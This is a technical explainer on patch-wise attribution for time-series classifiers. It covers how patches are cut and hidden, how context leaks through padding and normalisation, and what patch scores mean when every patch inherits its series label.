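# Patch-wise attribution for time-series classifiers: scoring short segments to explain a label

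## Time-series classifiers and the idea of explaining them by segments

Patch-wise attribution is a way of explaining why a time-series classifier gave a recording its label. The classifier is a program that takes in a whole recording, such as a heartbeat trace or the vibration of a motor, and returns one label for all of it, such as "normal" or "faulty". The method cuts the recording into short, usually overlapping pieces called patches, gives each patch a score, and draws the scores on the signal as colours or bars. If a motor is flagged as faulty, an engineer can then check the highlighted half-second for a problem.

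### One recording, one label

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals. When several sensors record at once, each sensor's measurements form a channel. In the standard collections, each series has one label for its whole length, and nobody has marked which part justifies the label, so explanations are useful but hard to check.

GunPoint is a widely used example that records two actors making two movements. According to the documentation of pyts, a Python library for classifying time series, the actors in the Gun-Draw class drew a replica gun from a hip holster, pointed it at a target for about a second and put it back. In the Point class, they did the same with an index finger. Each series gives the horizontal position of the actor's right hand at 150 time steps, so it has one channel. There are 50 series for training and 150 for testing. On a plot,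 both classes show a rise, a plateau and a fall.

A neural network that classifies such a series first computes a raw score for each class, its logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 2 for Point and 0.5 for Gun-Draw, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18. Softmax probabilities always sum to 1 across the available classes, even for an input that resembles none of them. When the input is a patch, a featureless stretch of plateau therefore gets class probabilities like any other patch.

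### Why single time steps are hard to read

The obvious way to explain a label is to score every time step. Saliency maps do this by measuring how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input value. They come from image recognition, where they work well because people can interpret the result. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) point out in their review, *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, that anyone can see why the comb matters in a picture of a rooster, but a time series often means little to a person without domain knowledge.

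In GunPoint, the same hand position occurs on the way up and on the way down, in both classes. Colouring that one value explains almost nothing, because the classes differ in how the hand moves over some stretch of time. LIME and SHAP, two general-purpose explanation methods, also have a technical problem with time series. They alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes, and they assume that the parts are independent, but adjacent time steps are not, as Theissler and colleagues point out.

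There is little evidence from users. In one study that the review describes, two doctors examined highlighted heartbeat traces and found no medical significance in the highlights, because none of them covered an entire interval. The same doctors accepted about half of the explanations on a second dataset.

Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2021) go further in *PatchX*, the paper that develops this kind of explanation most fully. They argue that a complete series overloads the reader's perception, and that saliency maps carry no information about the concept behind the highlighted points. They therefore propose explaining a small stretch at a time. They base this on earlier research into perception and cognitive load, and did not test it on readers. LEFTIST, another method that scores segments, provides some support, having done well in a user study with 194 participants. However, Theissler and colleagues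 warn that segments often remain relatively hard to interpret because the signal itself is unfamiliar, and that a badly chosen segment length can miss the relevant pattern altogether.

### Three questions behind a coloured segment

A coloured segment can come from three quite different calculations, and the plot alone does not show which.

A patch classifier estimates which class a single patch suggests on its own. It takes that patch as input, with the rest of the series hidden, and outputs a probability for each class.

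One can ask instead how much the piece added to the model's output. This has a plain answer when the output is a sum, and *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used the fact that in one common type of convolutional network it is. The last layer of such a network contains filters, which act as small pattern detectors, and filter $k$ produces a response $S_k(t)$ at each time $t$. The network adds up each filter's responses over time and weights the totals by $w_k^c$ for class $c$. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

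$$g_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_t S_k(t)=\sum_t M_c(t), \qquad M_c(t)=\sum_k w_k^c S_k(t)$$

so $M_c(t)$ is the amount that position $t$ contributed to the score for class $c$. The curve of these amounts goes by the name of class activation map. (Each response depends on a stretch of input around $t$, the receptive field, so the contribution belongs to that stretch and not to one measurement.)

Another way to explain a label is to remove segments and see the effect on the classifier's output. LEFTIST does this by dividing the series into equal segments, replacing some of them with constant values or random background from the training data, and working out each segment's importance from how the output changes. The result depends partly on the replacement values.

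The three answers can differ a lot for the same stretch of signal. Baydogan, in a dissertation on time-series classification, gives an artificial problem in which one class contains series with three peaks and the other contains series with two, wherever the peaks fall. Suppose the training data contain equally many of each, and all peaks look alike. Three out of every five peaks then come from three-peak series, so a well-trained patch classifier will give any patch with a single peak a probability of 0.6 for the three-peak class, even when the patch comes from a two-peak series.

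Another classifier might count the peaks in the whole series. Suppose its logit for the three-peak class is four times the number of peaks, minus ten, and its other logit is zero. Each peak then adds 4 to the first logit. Flattening one peak in a three-peak series lowers that logit from 2 to −2 and the probability of the class from 0.88 to 0.12, which flips the label. The same peak has now received the earlier score of 0.6, a logit contribution of 4 and a probability drop of 0.76. It would seem nearly irrelevant to a reader who saw only the 0.6 and decisive to one who saw only the drop.

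If a heartbeat recording contains two abnormal beats and either is enough for the label "abnormal", the beats are redundant. Removing only one does not change the label, although each beat alone would get a high probability of being abnormal. The term "patch score" is therefore ambiguous unless it is specified as a probability, a contribution or an effect of removal.

### Where the idea came from

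The idea that local segments might be enough to classify a time series predates deep learning. In *Pattern Extraction for Time Series Classification* (2001), Geurts argued that many time-series classification problems can be solved by detecting and combining local patterns. In *Segment and Combine Approach for Non-parametric Time-Series Classification* (2005), Geurts and Wehenkel took random segments of fixed length from each training series, labeled each segment with its series' class, and trained decision trees on the segments. To classify a new series, they added up the class probabilities of all its segments.

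They also plotted those probabilities along the time axis. In an artificial dataset called Trace, one class lacks a sharp early peak that two others have. The curves for the three classes stayed level until about time step 50. Where the peak appeared, the probability of the class without it fell; in the series without a peak, that probability rose at the same place. Around step 170, a small wave raised the probability of the one class that contains it. This is essentially patch-wise attribution, sixteen years before PatchX. But the best piece length ranged from 17% of the average series on one dataset to 80% on another, and a piece that covers 80% of a recording does not narrow down the explanation very much.

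Ye and Keogh, in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009), took a different route and searched for the single most telling piece. A shapelet is a short subsequence that separates the classes by its presence or absence. To test a candidate, their algorithm slides it along every series in the training set and records the smallest distance at any position, so that a small number means the shape occurs somewhere. It then looks for the distance threshold that best splits the series into two groups. The measure of "best" is information gain. For a set $D$ with proportions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of two classes, the entropy is

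$$I(D) = -p_A\log p_A - p_B\log p_B$$

which is zero when only one class is present. The gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups, weighted by their size. In an example from the paper, six series of class A and four of class B split into a group of five As and a group with the remaining A and all the Bs, for a gain of 0.42. The candidate with the highest gain becomes the shapelet, and further shapelets can refine the split in a decision tree.

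On GunPoint, the search found a dip near the end of the Point recordings. When the actor drops her empty hand to her side, inertia carries it slightly too far and she corrects. When she is holding a gun, she feels for the holster and there is no dip. The decision tree classified 93.3% of the 150 test series correctly, against 91.3% for a standard nearest-neighbour method, a difference of three recordings. The dip matters more than this small gain in accuracy because anyone can check what it means against the video.

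A class activation map gives a somewhat different picture of the same data. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review of neural methods, applied such maps to two networks trained on GunPoint. The plateau contributed nothing to the decision, as one would hope, but the raising of the arm also seemed to matter. The two results are compatible, because Ye and Keogh searched the data for the best divider between the classes, while an activation map describes what one trained network computes, and a network may use several differences even when one is enough. Fast shapelet methods also often search at random, so their explanations may change from one run to the next, as Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues object in *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (2024).

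Segment-based classifiers also draw on bag-of-features models, which treat an object as a loose collection of parts and summarise the parts. Baydogan describes image classifiers that gave each region of a picture the class of the whole picture, trained on the regions and then predicted a label for the picture. This is a case of multiple instance learning, in which bags have labels but the instances inside them do not. In *A Bag-of-Features Framework to Classify Time Series*, Baydogan, Runger and Tuv applied the approach to time series, using subsequences of random position and length as the parts. According to pyts' *Classification of raw time series*, the method sorts the subsequences' class probabilities into bins, averages them, and trains a second classifier on the summary.

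P2ExNet (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020) is a neural network built around prototypes, which are typical patches that it learns during training. It compares the patches of a new series with the prototypes and computes the class from the weighted similarities, so it can explain a label by showing which parts of the series resemble which prototypes. It was more accurate than a similar network without prototypes on four of eight datasets and less accurate on the other four, with a gain of seven percentage points on one dataset and a loss of six on another. On FordA, a two-class dataset of series with 500 steps, overwriting about half of the data with the best-matching prototypes left 99.9% of predictions unchanged, compared with 23% for the worst-matching prototypes. PatchX, which the same researchers introduced in 2021, doesn't use prototypes. It classifies each patch directly and passes the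 results to a conventional classifier, which labels the series.

Researchers have also continued to work on learned patterns. *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) extends prototypes to series with many channels. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *INSHAPE*, argue that a shapelet that fits a whole dataset on average often fits an individual series badly, so drawing it on that series can mislead. They add that most methods find each shapelet without considering the order of shapelets or how they interact. INSHAPE divides each series at the points where that series changes, keeps only the segments that best predict the label, and bases its final prediction on those segments alone.

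### What kind of explanation, and what makes it good

A built-in explanation comes directly from the quantities that the model used to predict. Examples are P2ExNet's similarities, the class activation map, and PatchX's patch probabilities, which feed its final classifier. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training. LEFTIST, LIME and SHAP need only a finished classifier they can query, so they are convenient when nobody wants to replace a working model. However, Małkus and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation may be inaccurate about how the model works. A model with built-in explanations can also be hard to understand as a whole, even when its parts are readable. *Deep learning for time series classification* criticizes a well-known shapelet classifier because it combines many separate classifiers, which makes the effect of any one shapelet on their decisions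 unclear.

The quality of an explanation has two parts, faithfulness and localisation. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Localisation is how well it marks the time steps known to carry the class, which we can measure only when we know those steps. When Mercier and colleagues compared PatchX with SHAP and LIME on artificial series with a single abnormal spike, all three methods succeeded at localisation by finding the spike.

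An overlay can do well on localisation without being faithful to the network. If a GunPoint network decided entirely by how the arm rises, an overlay that coloured the dip at the end would mark a real difference between the classes but misdescribe the network. If the network instead relied on a flaw in the recording equipment that happened to accompany one class, a faithful overlay would colour the flaw and do badly on localisation. It would still be more useful than an overlay that localised well to anyone deciding whether to trust the network.

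## Cutting the series and hiding the rest from the classifier

A patch classifier's score describes one short stretch of signal only if the network had no information about the rest of the series. Keeping that information out is harder than it sounds. The extra information tends to help predict the label, so a network that gets it can look better than one that doesn't.

### Patch length and stride

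Three numbers determine the patches: the length of the series $T$, the patch length $l$ and the stride $s$, all in time steps. Counting steps from 0, patch $j$ starts at step $js$ and ends at step $js+l-1$. If the series has several channels, the patch includes all of them over that stretch. The number of full patches is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{T-l}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

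A series of 50 steps, cut into patches of length 10 with a stride of 5, gives nine full patches, starting at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 40. Suppose the series is noise except for a one-step peak at step 22, and that this peak makes the series abnormal. Only two patches contain the peak, one covering steps 15 to 24 and the other steps 20 to 29. The other seven look normal even though they come from an abnormal series.

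Overlap matters because a boundary can cut a pattern in two. If the patches reach the end of the series, a pattern of $w$ steps fits whole inside at least one patch, wherever it falls, as long as $w \le l-s+1$. Here the limit is six steps. With a stride of 10, which leaves no overlap, the limit falls to one step. A stride of 1 raises it to ten but requires 41 patches instead of nine.

Full patches don't always reach the end of a series. ElectricDevices, one of the datasets used for PatchX, has 96 steps per series, so the same settings give 18 full patches and leave out the last step. Mercier and colleagues' formula for PatchX includes every patch that starts inside the series, which adds a patch of six steps and another of one step. In the 50-step example, it adds a tenth patch covering steps 45 to 49. These truncated patches cover the end of the signal, but their scores are based on less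 data than the others. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, a recent patch-based classifier, handle the problem with a mask that excludes padded windows from the prediction.

### Zeros, markers and shifts

The simplest way to hide the rest of the series is to give the network only the ten values in the patch. Such a network accepts just one patch length, however, and Mercier and colleagues wanted to use several lengths in the same network. They therefore kept every input as long as the full series and tried three ways of presenting the patch, alone or together:

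- Set every value outside the patch to zero. For the patch starting at step 20, steps 0 to 19 and 30 to 49 become zero.
- Add a marker channel that shows which steps belong to the patch.
- Shift the patch to the start of the input, so that steps 20 to 29 occupy positions 0 to 9. This option needs the zeros as well, to show where the patch ends.

They compared five combinations on the Anomaly dataset, which has artificial series of 50 steps and three channels. The accuracies are percentages:

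| Input to the network | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series plus marker | 100.0 | 98.54 | 98.41 |
| Zeros outside the patch | 98.50 | 98.29 | 98.01 |
| Zeros plus marker | 98.59 | 98.57 | 98.27 |
| Zeros plus shift | 98.30 | 98.04 | 98.04 |
| Zeros, marker and shift | 98.61 | 98.40 | 98.27 |

The first row has the highest training and test accuracy, but Mercier and colleagues declared it invalid because the network was classifying the whole series and ignoring the marker. They had looked at a patch with no anomaly, taken from a series with a peak elsewhere. The network classified the patch as an anomaly, and a saliency map showed that it had used the peak outside the patch. When they set the values outside the patch to zero, the network classified the patch itself.

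In the 50-step example, a network with this fault would give all nine patches a high probability of being abnormal. The overlay would then colour the whole series, so it would not show the reader where the peak is.

The faulty run did not look worse because of how the training patches are labeled. Each patch inherits the label of its series, so the seven normal-looking patches in the example are all labeled "abnormal". A proper patch classifier receives only the patches and cannot reliably tell these seven from patches of normal series, so it has to make errors during training. The leak removes these errors because a network that receives the whole series can find the peak and classify all nine patches as "abnormal".

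The accuracies in the table also appear to be for whole series, since the 98.27% for zeros plus marker matches the whole-series accuracy that the paper gives elsewhere for patches of length 10. A network that classifies the whole series instead of a single patch loses no accuracy when a second classifier combines its outputs. The only sign of a problem in the numbers is the gap between training and validation accuracy, which is 1.46 percentage points for the faulty run and at most 0.26 for the others, and few people would reject a model because of a gap that size.

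The paper's main comparison also gives PatchX an accuracy of 98.41% on this dataset, the same figure as the invalid run, while the best valid setting reported elsewhere in the paper reaches 98.29%. This could be a coincidence, because the FordA figure in the main comparison doesn't match any of the other published settings either. The difference is also only 0.12 percentage points.

Setting the values outside the patch to zero makes this kind of leak impossible because those values are no longer in the input. A marker alone leaves them there, so the leak has to be checked for. It can be tested directly by keeping the patch fixed, replacing everything around it with signal from another series, and seeing whether the class probabilities change.

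Filling the hidden part with zeros can still create false features. If a patch comes from a plateau at 1.5, the network receives a rectangle with two sharp edges that never occurred in the recording. PatchX trains on such inputs, so its network can learn to ignore the edges. The marker channel also helps, because it distinguishes real zero readings from filler.

### How long a patch needs to be

Mercier and colleagues also varied the patch length on five datasets, always with a stride of half the length. The final classifier was a support vector machine. The test accuracies, again in percent, were:

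| Dataset | Steps per series | Length 10 | Length 20 | Both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 96 | 65.78 | 69.06 | 69.29 |
| DailyAndSportActivities | 60 | 99.66 | 99.74 | 99.82 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 206 | 94.82 | 95.17 | 94.36 |
| FordA | 500 | 51.59 | 89.17 | 87.20 |
| Anomaly | 50 | 98.27 | 98.14 | 98.29 |

FordA has two classes, so 51.59% is close to guessing. Doubling the patch length raised accuracy by almost 38 points, although the longer patches cover only 4% of a series. Whatever separates the two classes apparently does not fit into ten steps. Longer patches brought no improvement on the Anomaly dataset, where the feature to find is a point.

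The experiment changed length and stride together, so its results don't show which one mattered. By the formula above, the shorter setting guarantees that patterns of up to six steps stay whole, and the longer setting guarantees this for up to eleven. A run with length 10 and stride 1 would have helped separate the effects of length and stride.

Using both lengths is a reasonable precaution when the right one is unknown. Mercier and colleagues say their method automatically handles settings that are irrelevant to the label. That is mostly true on FordA, where combining the lengths recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy but still scored two points below length 20 alone. On CharacterTrajectories, the combination did slightly worse than either length alone.

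Longer patches make the explanation coarser. In the 50-step example, a high score for steps 20 to 29 does not show which of the ten steps caused it. With length 20 and stride 10, the peak at step 22 falls in patches covering steps 10 to 29 and 20 to 39, and each score refers to 40% of the series. A slow oscillation may only be recognisable in a long patch, but locating a spike requires a short one. No length suits both, and the shortest patch that gives good accuracy is probably the best starting point.

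A smaller stride helps somewhat because it places patches at more positions without shortening them, but it requires more computation. With a patch length of 20 and a stride of 10, the 2,520 training series of FordA produce 123,480 full patches, and halving the stride would nearly double that.

### Position as a clue

Zeros outside the patch hide the values there but reveal where the patch was. If the non-zero values occupy positions 20 to 29, the patch's starting position, step 20, can be inferred from the input. Shifting the patch to the start removes this information.

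Whether position counts as a leak depends on the question. *InceptionTime* (2019), which introduced a widely used neural network for time series, includes an artificial problem that shows why. Each series consists of weak noise and a pattern that looks the same in both classes but appears in a different region for each. A shifted patch containing the pattern is useless here because it loses the pattern's original position. If the patch stays in place, the network can identify the class from it. The network can also identify the class from a patch of pure noise, because if class A's region contains only noise, the series must belong to class B. That inference is correct, but a reader who sees a strip of noise with a high score for class B will not find the reason in the strip.

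On the Anomaly dataset, shifting made almost no difference (98.01% without it and 98.04% with it, both without a marker). Mercier and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which timing doesn't matter. Timing would matter for heartbeats cut to begin at the same point in the cycle, because a bump that is normal early in the cycle can be abnormal later.

### Padding at the ends

Convolutional networks also get information about position from padding. A filter that covers several steps extends past the ends of the series, where the missing values are usually filled with zeros. Suppose a series ends on a flat stretch at −1.2, and a filter subtracts the value on its left from the value on its right. The filter outputs 0 along the flat stretch. At the final step, the value on its right is a padding zero, so it outputs 0 − (−1.2) = 1.2, as if the signal had jumped.

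Studies of image networks have found that padding matters a good deal. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), a network trained without zero padding was much worse at finding salient objects in pictures. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared four kinds of padding and found that zeros gave the network the strongest information about position.

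*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) also provides direct evidence for time series. It introduces MILLET, a family of classifiers that score every time point. Zero padding biased these models towards the start and end of the series, and repeating the boundary value instead reduced the bias. In the example above, this would mean continuing the flat stretch at −1.2.

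They measured the effect by adding MILLET's components one at a time on three datasets. They scored explanation quality by comparing how fast the prediction deteriorates when they remove the highest-scoring time points first with how fast it does when they remove points at random. A higher score is better. Changing the padding raised the average score across the three datasets from 0.840 to 2.064, but nearly all of the gain came from FaceAll, which rose from 0.633 to 4.023. The other two gained 0.05 and 0.23. FaceAll also had the largest gain in balanced accuracy, from 0.911 to 0.967.

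The three datasets were the ones on which MILLET had improved accuracy most, so they are not a fair sample. Early and colleagues also warn that the order in which they added the components affects the results. Still, repeating the boundary value takes little effort and is worth trying if the overlays keep colouring the two ends of the series. It doesn't remove the edges that zero-filling creates around a patch, because those zeros are part of the input.

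### Receptive fields wider than the patch

Some methods never cut the input. They run the network once over the whole series and read off a score at each position, which is faster than running it on every patch. What each score depends on is then a matter of the receptive field. For a network with $d$ layers, filters of length $k_i$ and filters that move one step at a time, *InceptionTime* gives its width as

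$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{d}(k_i-1)$$

That network has six layers and its longest filters cover 40 steps, so the receptive field is 1 + 6 × 39 = 235 steps. This is nearly half the length of a FordA series and longer than a GunPoint series.

An appendix to *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) gives formulas for the edges of the field that allow for stride and padding. When every layer has a stride of 1, the field of the output at step $t$ runs from $t-\sum p_i$ to $t+\sum (k_i-1-p_i)$, where $k_i$ is the filter length of layer $i$ and $p_i$ is its padding. With three layers of filter length 5 and padding 2, the output at step 22 has a field from step 16 to step 28. A patch score that averaged such outputs over steps 20 to 29 would depend on steps 14 to 35.

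Classifiers tend to be more accurate with wide receptive fields. In *InceptionTime*'s experiments, longer artificial series needed wider fields, and on real datasets a shallower network with a narrower field did significantly worse. Making the network deeper than its default of six layers did not help on the real data, probably because of overfitting. The formula gives only the field's maximum extent. Inputs near the edge often have little influence, so the region that substantially affects the output can be much smaller.

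The receptive field can also underestimate how much of the series affects an output. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) shows that some normalisation layers carry information from the whole series to every position. Such a layer subtracts the mean of its input and divides by the standard deviation. If it computes these along the whole series, each output depends on every input, however short the filters are.

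Tian tested this on artificial sequences of 4,096 positions, where each position had one of two labels. When the labels rarely switched, a network with a receptive field of nine positions labelled 96.7% of positions correctly. The best possible accuracy is 54.8% from nine positions alone and 97.6% from the whole sequence. The network also had access to the sequence's average, which indicates the more common label. The effect weakened as the labels switched more often.

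Every patch in a series inherits the same label, so classifiers that score patches in one shared pass over the signal seem especially exposed to the leak, although Tian did not test them. The leak is also hard to find by changing one value at a time. In Tian's network, a distant position had only about 0.00003 times as much influence on the layer's output at a given position as that position's own input had, but together the other positions exactly cancelled the input's influence.

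This can happen with group normalisation, instance normalisation, and layer normalisation that runs over the whole sequence. It doesn't happen with batch normalisation after training, because the layer then uses stored averages. PatchX avoids the problem whichever layer is used if each zero-filled patch is a separate input, because the layer then averages only the patch and the zeros.

Xie and colleagues argue that raw patches do not contain enough information, so AnchorMoE deliberately adds context by comparing each patch with the average of all patches before scoring it. The scores are still exact contributions that add up to the logit. But a patch's contribution can change when the signal changes elsewhere, so it doesn't measure the evidence from that patch alone.

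### Normalisation before the cut

Zero-filling cannot remove information already in the patch's own values. The standard preparation for time series, z-normalisation, subtracts the mean of the whole series from every value and divides by the standard deviation, so each value then depends on all the others. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which documents the main collection of benchmark datasets, notes that its series come already normalised, except for some of the newer ones.

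In the 50-step example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the peak has a height of 20. The peak raises the standard deviation of the series to about 3. After normalisation, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 1 in a normal series. The patch covering steps 0 to 9 doesn't include the peak, but it is now unusually smooth. A patch classifier could learn that smooth patches are abnormal and give this one a high score because of a peak 13 steps away.

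The best evidence on whether classifiers benefit from this comes from early classification, which tries to label a series from its first part. In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) added a random offset between −1 and 1 to each GunPoint test series, which is roughly like tilting the camera by 1.9 degrees. The accuracy of six early classifiers fell by 18 to 37 points, in the worst case from 95.3% to 58.7%. The classifiers evidently relied on a level that nobody can calculate before the recording ends, though relying on that level is not quite the same as using early values to infer later ones.

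A reply, *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021), accepted that normalisation leaks information about the rest of the series but pointed out that many methods don't require it. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) then tested the effect of this leak by running nine methods on 35 datasets, both in their original form and normalised. Only one method had a lower average cost, counting both errors and delay, on the normalised data, and two did significantly worse.

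The leak exists, but these methods mostly did not benefit from it. None of the experiments included a patch classifier, which may behave differently because training on inherited labels favors any clue that appears in every patch.

Normalising each patch separately closes the leak completely, but it also discards most of the information about size. For example, in a ten-step patch with the same noise, peaks of height 5 and 20 become roughly 2.5 and 3. Another option is to scale every series by the same constants, taken from the training set. This preserves size, but it also preserves irrelevant differences, such as camera tilt, that whole-series normalisation would remove.

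## Training a patch classifier when only whole series are labelled

Each patch inherits the label of its series, so most of the patches labelled "anomaly" in the 50-step example look normal. If a network is ideally trained on such labels, a score of 0.9 still has an exact meaning.

### The loss over all patches

Mercier and colleagues train their network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let $\Phi_c(x_i^p)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for patch $p$ of series $i$. Let $y_{i,c}$ be 1 if series $i$ has class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The loss for one patch is

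$$H(x_i^p, y_i) = -\sum_c y_{i,c}\,\log \Phi_c(x_i^p)$$

Only the term for the inherited label is not zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. The training loss is the average over all $P$ patches of all $N$ series:

$$L = \frac{1}{N P}\sum_{i}\sum_{p} H(x_i^p, y_i)$$

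The label $y_i$ has no index for the patch, because all patches of a series share it.

### What the best possible score means

Suppose that some pattern occurs $m$ times among the training patches, $m_1$ times with the label "normal" and $m_2$ times with the label "anomaly". The network has to give the same output each time, because the input is the same. If it gives "normal" the probability $q$, these patches add

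$$-m_1 \log q - m_2 \log(1-q)$$

to the total loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m_1/q = m_2/(1-q)$, and so $q = m_1/(m_1+m_2)$. The best output is the share of "normal" among the labels that came with the pattern. The same holds for any number of classes. As the data grow, the share approaches $P(\text{class} \mid \text{patch})$, the probability that a patch with this pattern comes from a series of the given class.

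Statisticians call a loss a strictly proper scoring rule if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Cross-entropy, also called log loss, has this property. *TimEE* (2026), which introduces a time-series classifier, relies on it when using log loss to evaluate predicted probabilities.

A patch score of this kind describes how patterns and labels occur together in the data, not how abnormal the patch is. *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) defines the same quantity by picking a series at random and then picking one patch from it. The score is how often a patch like this one comes from a positive series.

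Suppose the 50-step example has equal numbers of normal and anomalous series, and all patches of noise without a peak count as one pattern, "flat". A normal series has nine flat patches and an anomalous one has seven, so a flat patch scores 9/16 = 0.5625 for "normal" and 7/16 = 0.4375 for "anomaly". The peak occurs only in anomalous series, so both patches that contain it score 1.0 for "anomaly".

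These scores are the best that training can achieve, yet their average loss is still about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a network that always answers 50:50. Patch accuracy against the inherited labels cannot exceed 11 in 18, or 61%, because the seven flat patches of each anomalous series always count as errors. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that training had failed, although the network has found the peak and every series can be classified correctly from its patches.

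### Class balance and series length

The score of a flat patch also depends on things that have nothing to do with the patch. If a fraction $\pi$ of the series are anomalous, and each series has $n$ patches, of which $w$ contain the peak in an anomalous series, then a flat patch scores

$$P(\text{normal} \mid \text{flat}) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,n}{n - \pi w}$$

| Steps per series | Anomalous series | Flat patch, score for "normal" |
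|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.13 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.51 |

The peak scores 1.0 for "anomaly" in every row. The flat patch goes from almost certainly normal to probably anomalous, although its signal has not changed. "Anomaly" becomes its likelier class when more than 9/16 of the series are anomalous. Above that share, an overlay that colours each patch by its likelier class would mark every patch of every series as an anomaly.

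A 500-step series has 99 patches, and the peak still occupies only two of them. Patches like the other 97 are almost equally common in both classes, so their score is close to 0.5.

Dividing a score by the class's share of the training patches makes it easier to interpret. If 10% of the series are anomalous, the flat patch's 0.92 is 1.02 times the 0.90 that any patch would get by default, so it is almost no evidence of normality. The peak's 1.0 is ten times the 0.10 default for "anomaly".

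### Class-specific, shared and unrelated patches

Mercier and colleagues sort patches into three types. A class-specific pattern occurs in only one class, so its label is correct and its score is high. A shared pattern occurs in several classes and gets medium scores for them. An unrelated pattern has nothing to do with the label. Mercier and colleagues concede that unrelated patches are mislabelled, but argue that minimising the loss can handle them because they are a minority.

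The example contradicts the assumption that only a minority of patches are mislabelled. Seven of the nine patches in an anomalous series look normal, as do 97 of 99 in the 500-step version. Real recordings can be similar. *A Closer Look at Weak Label Learning for Audio Events* (2018) describes a ten-second clip in which the tagged sound is present for a total of one second, and treats this kind of label noise as inherent to learning from clip-level tags.

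Training can work even when most patches are mislabeled, as long as the mislabeled patches also occur in normal series. The flat patches do, which keeps their score for "anomaly" below 1.0. The peak never occurs in a normal series, so it scores 1.0 however many flat patches surround it.

One could defend the claim by counting flat patches as shared, since both classes contain them. The unrelated type would then include only patterns that occur in a single class by accident, such as a loose electrode in one abnormal recording. These may well be a minority, but the classifier cannot distinguish them from class-specific patterns, so they get a score of 1.0.

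Mercier and colleagues plotted histograms of patch confidence, the highest class probability for each patch, on four datasets to show how the types are distributed. On DailyAndSportActivities, most patches had high confidence, which they interpret as a sign of patterns unique to one activity. CharacterTrajectories, which records pen movements, was similar, but some patterns were shared between letters, such as "e" and "o", which differ only in the first and last parts of the signal. The Anomaly dataset had fewer class-exclusive patches because its anomalies are single points, and FordA had a mixture of all three types.

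These interpretations are plausible, but the histograms are hard to compare across datasets. Confidence cannot fall below one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.5 on FordA and 0.05 on CharacterTrajectories with its 20 classes. A value of 0.5 on CharacterTrajectories could come from a stroke that two letters share equally, while on FordA it means that the patch favours neither class. With only two classes, confidence therefore cannot separate shared patterns from unrelated ones. Patches also differ in size, since ten steps contain 450 numbers in DailyAndSportActivities, which has 45 channels, and 30 in the Anomaly dataset.

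### The multiple instance assumption

Multiple instance learning starts from a different idea of what a patch's label is. It supposes that every instance has a true label that nobody has recorded. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative if none is. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *TimeMIL*, write this out for time series, with time points as the instances:

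$$y_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sum_t y_i^t = 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With more than two classes, they ask the same question for each class against the rest.

Under this assumption, the seven flat patches of an anomalous series are normal, and a perfect instance classifier would give them 1.0 for "normal". A patch classifier trained perfectly on inherited labels gives them 0.5625. Both numbers are correct, but the first describes the content of the patch, which is usually what readers of an overlay want to know, and the second describes the series the patch probably came from.

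The assumption suits faults and abnormal heartbeats, where one bad stretch is enough to determine the label. It fails when the class depends on several instances together. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), gives the examples of a traffic jam, which takes many cars, and a beach picture, which needs both sand and water because sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the sea. The assumption also fails for the series with two or three identical peaks, because no single peak shows how many there are.

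### When inherited labels are good enough

Under the standard assumption, the only errors in inherited labels are normal patches labelled "anomaly". Doran and Ray proved that a classifier trained in the ordinary way on such labels can still rank instances well, given enough data. Positive instances occur only in positive bags, so their ideal score is 1. If every negative instance occurs in negative bags at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, its ideal score is at most $1-\gamma$, so it ranks lower. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a similar result about rankings for a broad class of label noise.

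A classifier can rank instances well but label them poorly. In one of Doran and Ray's artificial tests, negative instances carried the wrong label 90% of the time. With enough data, a linear classifier still ranked a random positive instance above a random negative one at least 95% of the time, but its accuracy never exceeded 50.2% because with the usual cut-off it called almost everything positive. Doran and Ray also found that, on 12 image datasets, classifiers trained on inherited labels were poor at labelling image segments but ranked them as well as the best specialised methods did. A follow-up, *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, supported the ranking result on 55 datasets.

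For patch classifiers, this suggests that the order of the scores is more reliable than their values. An overlay of the patches that score highest for "anomaly" can be right even when an overlay of every patch scoring above 0.5 is useless.

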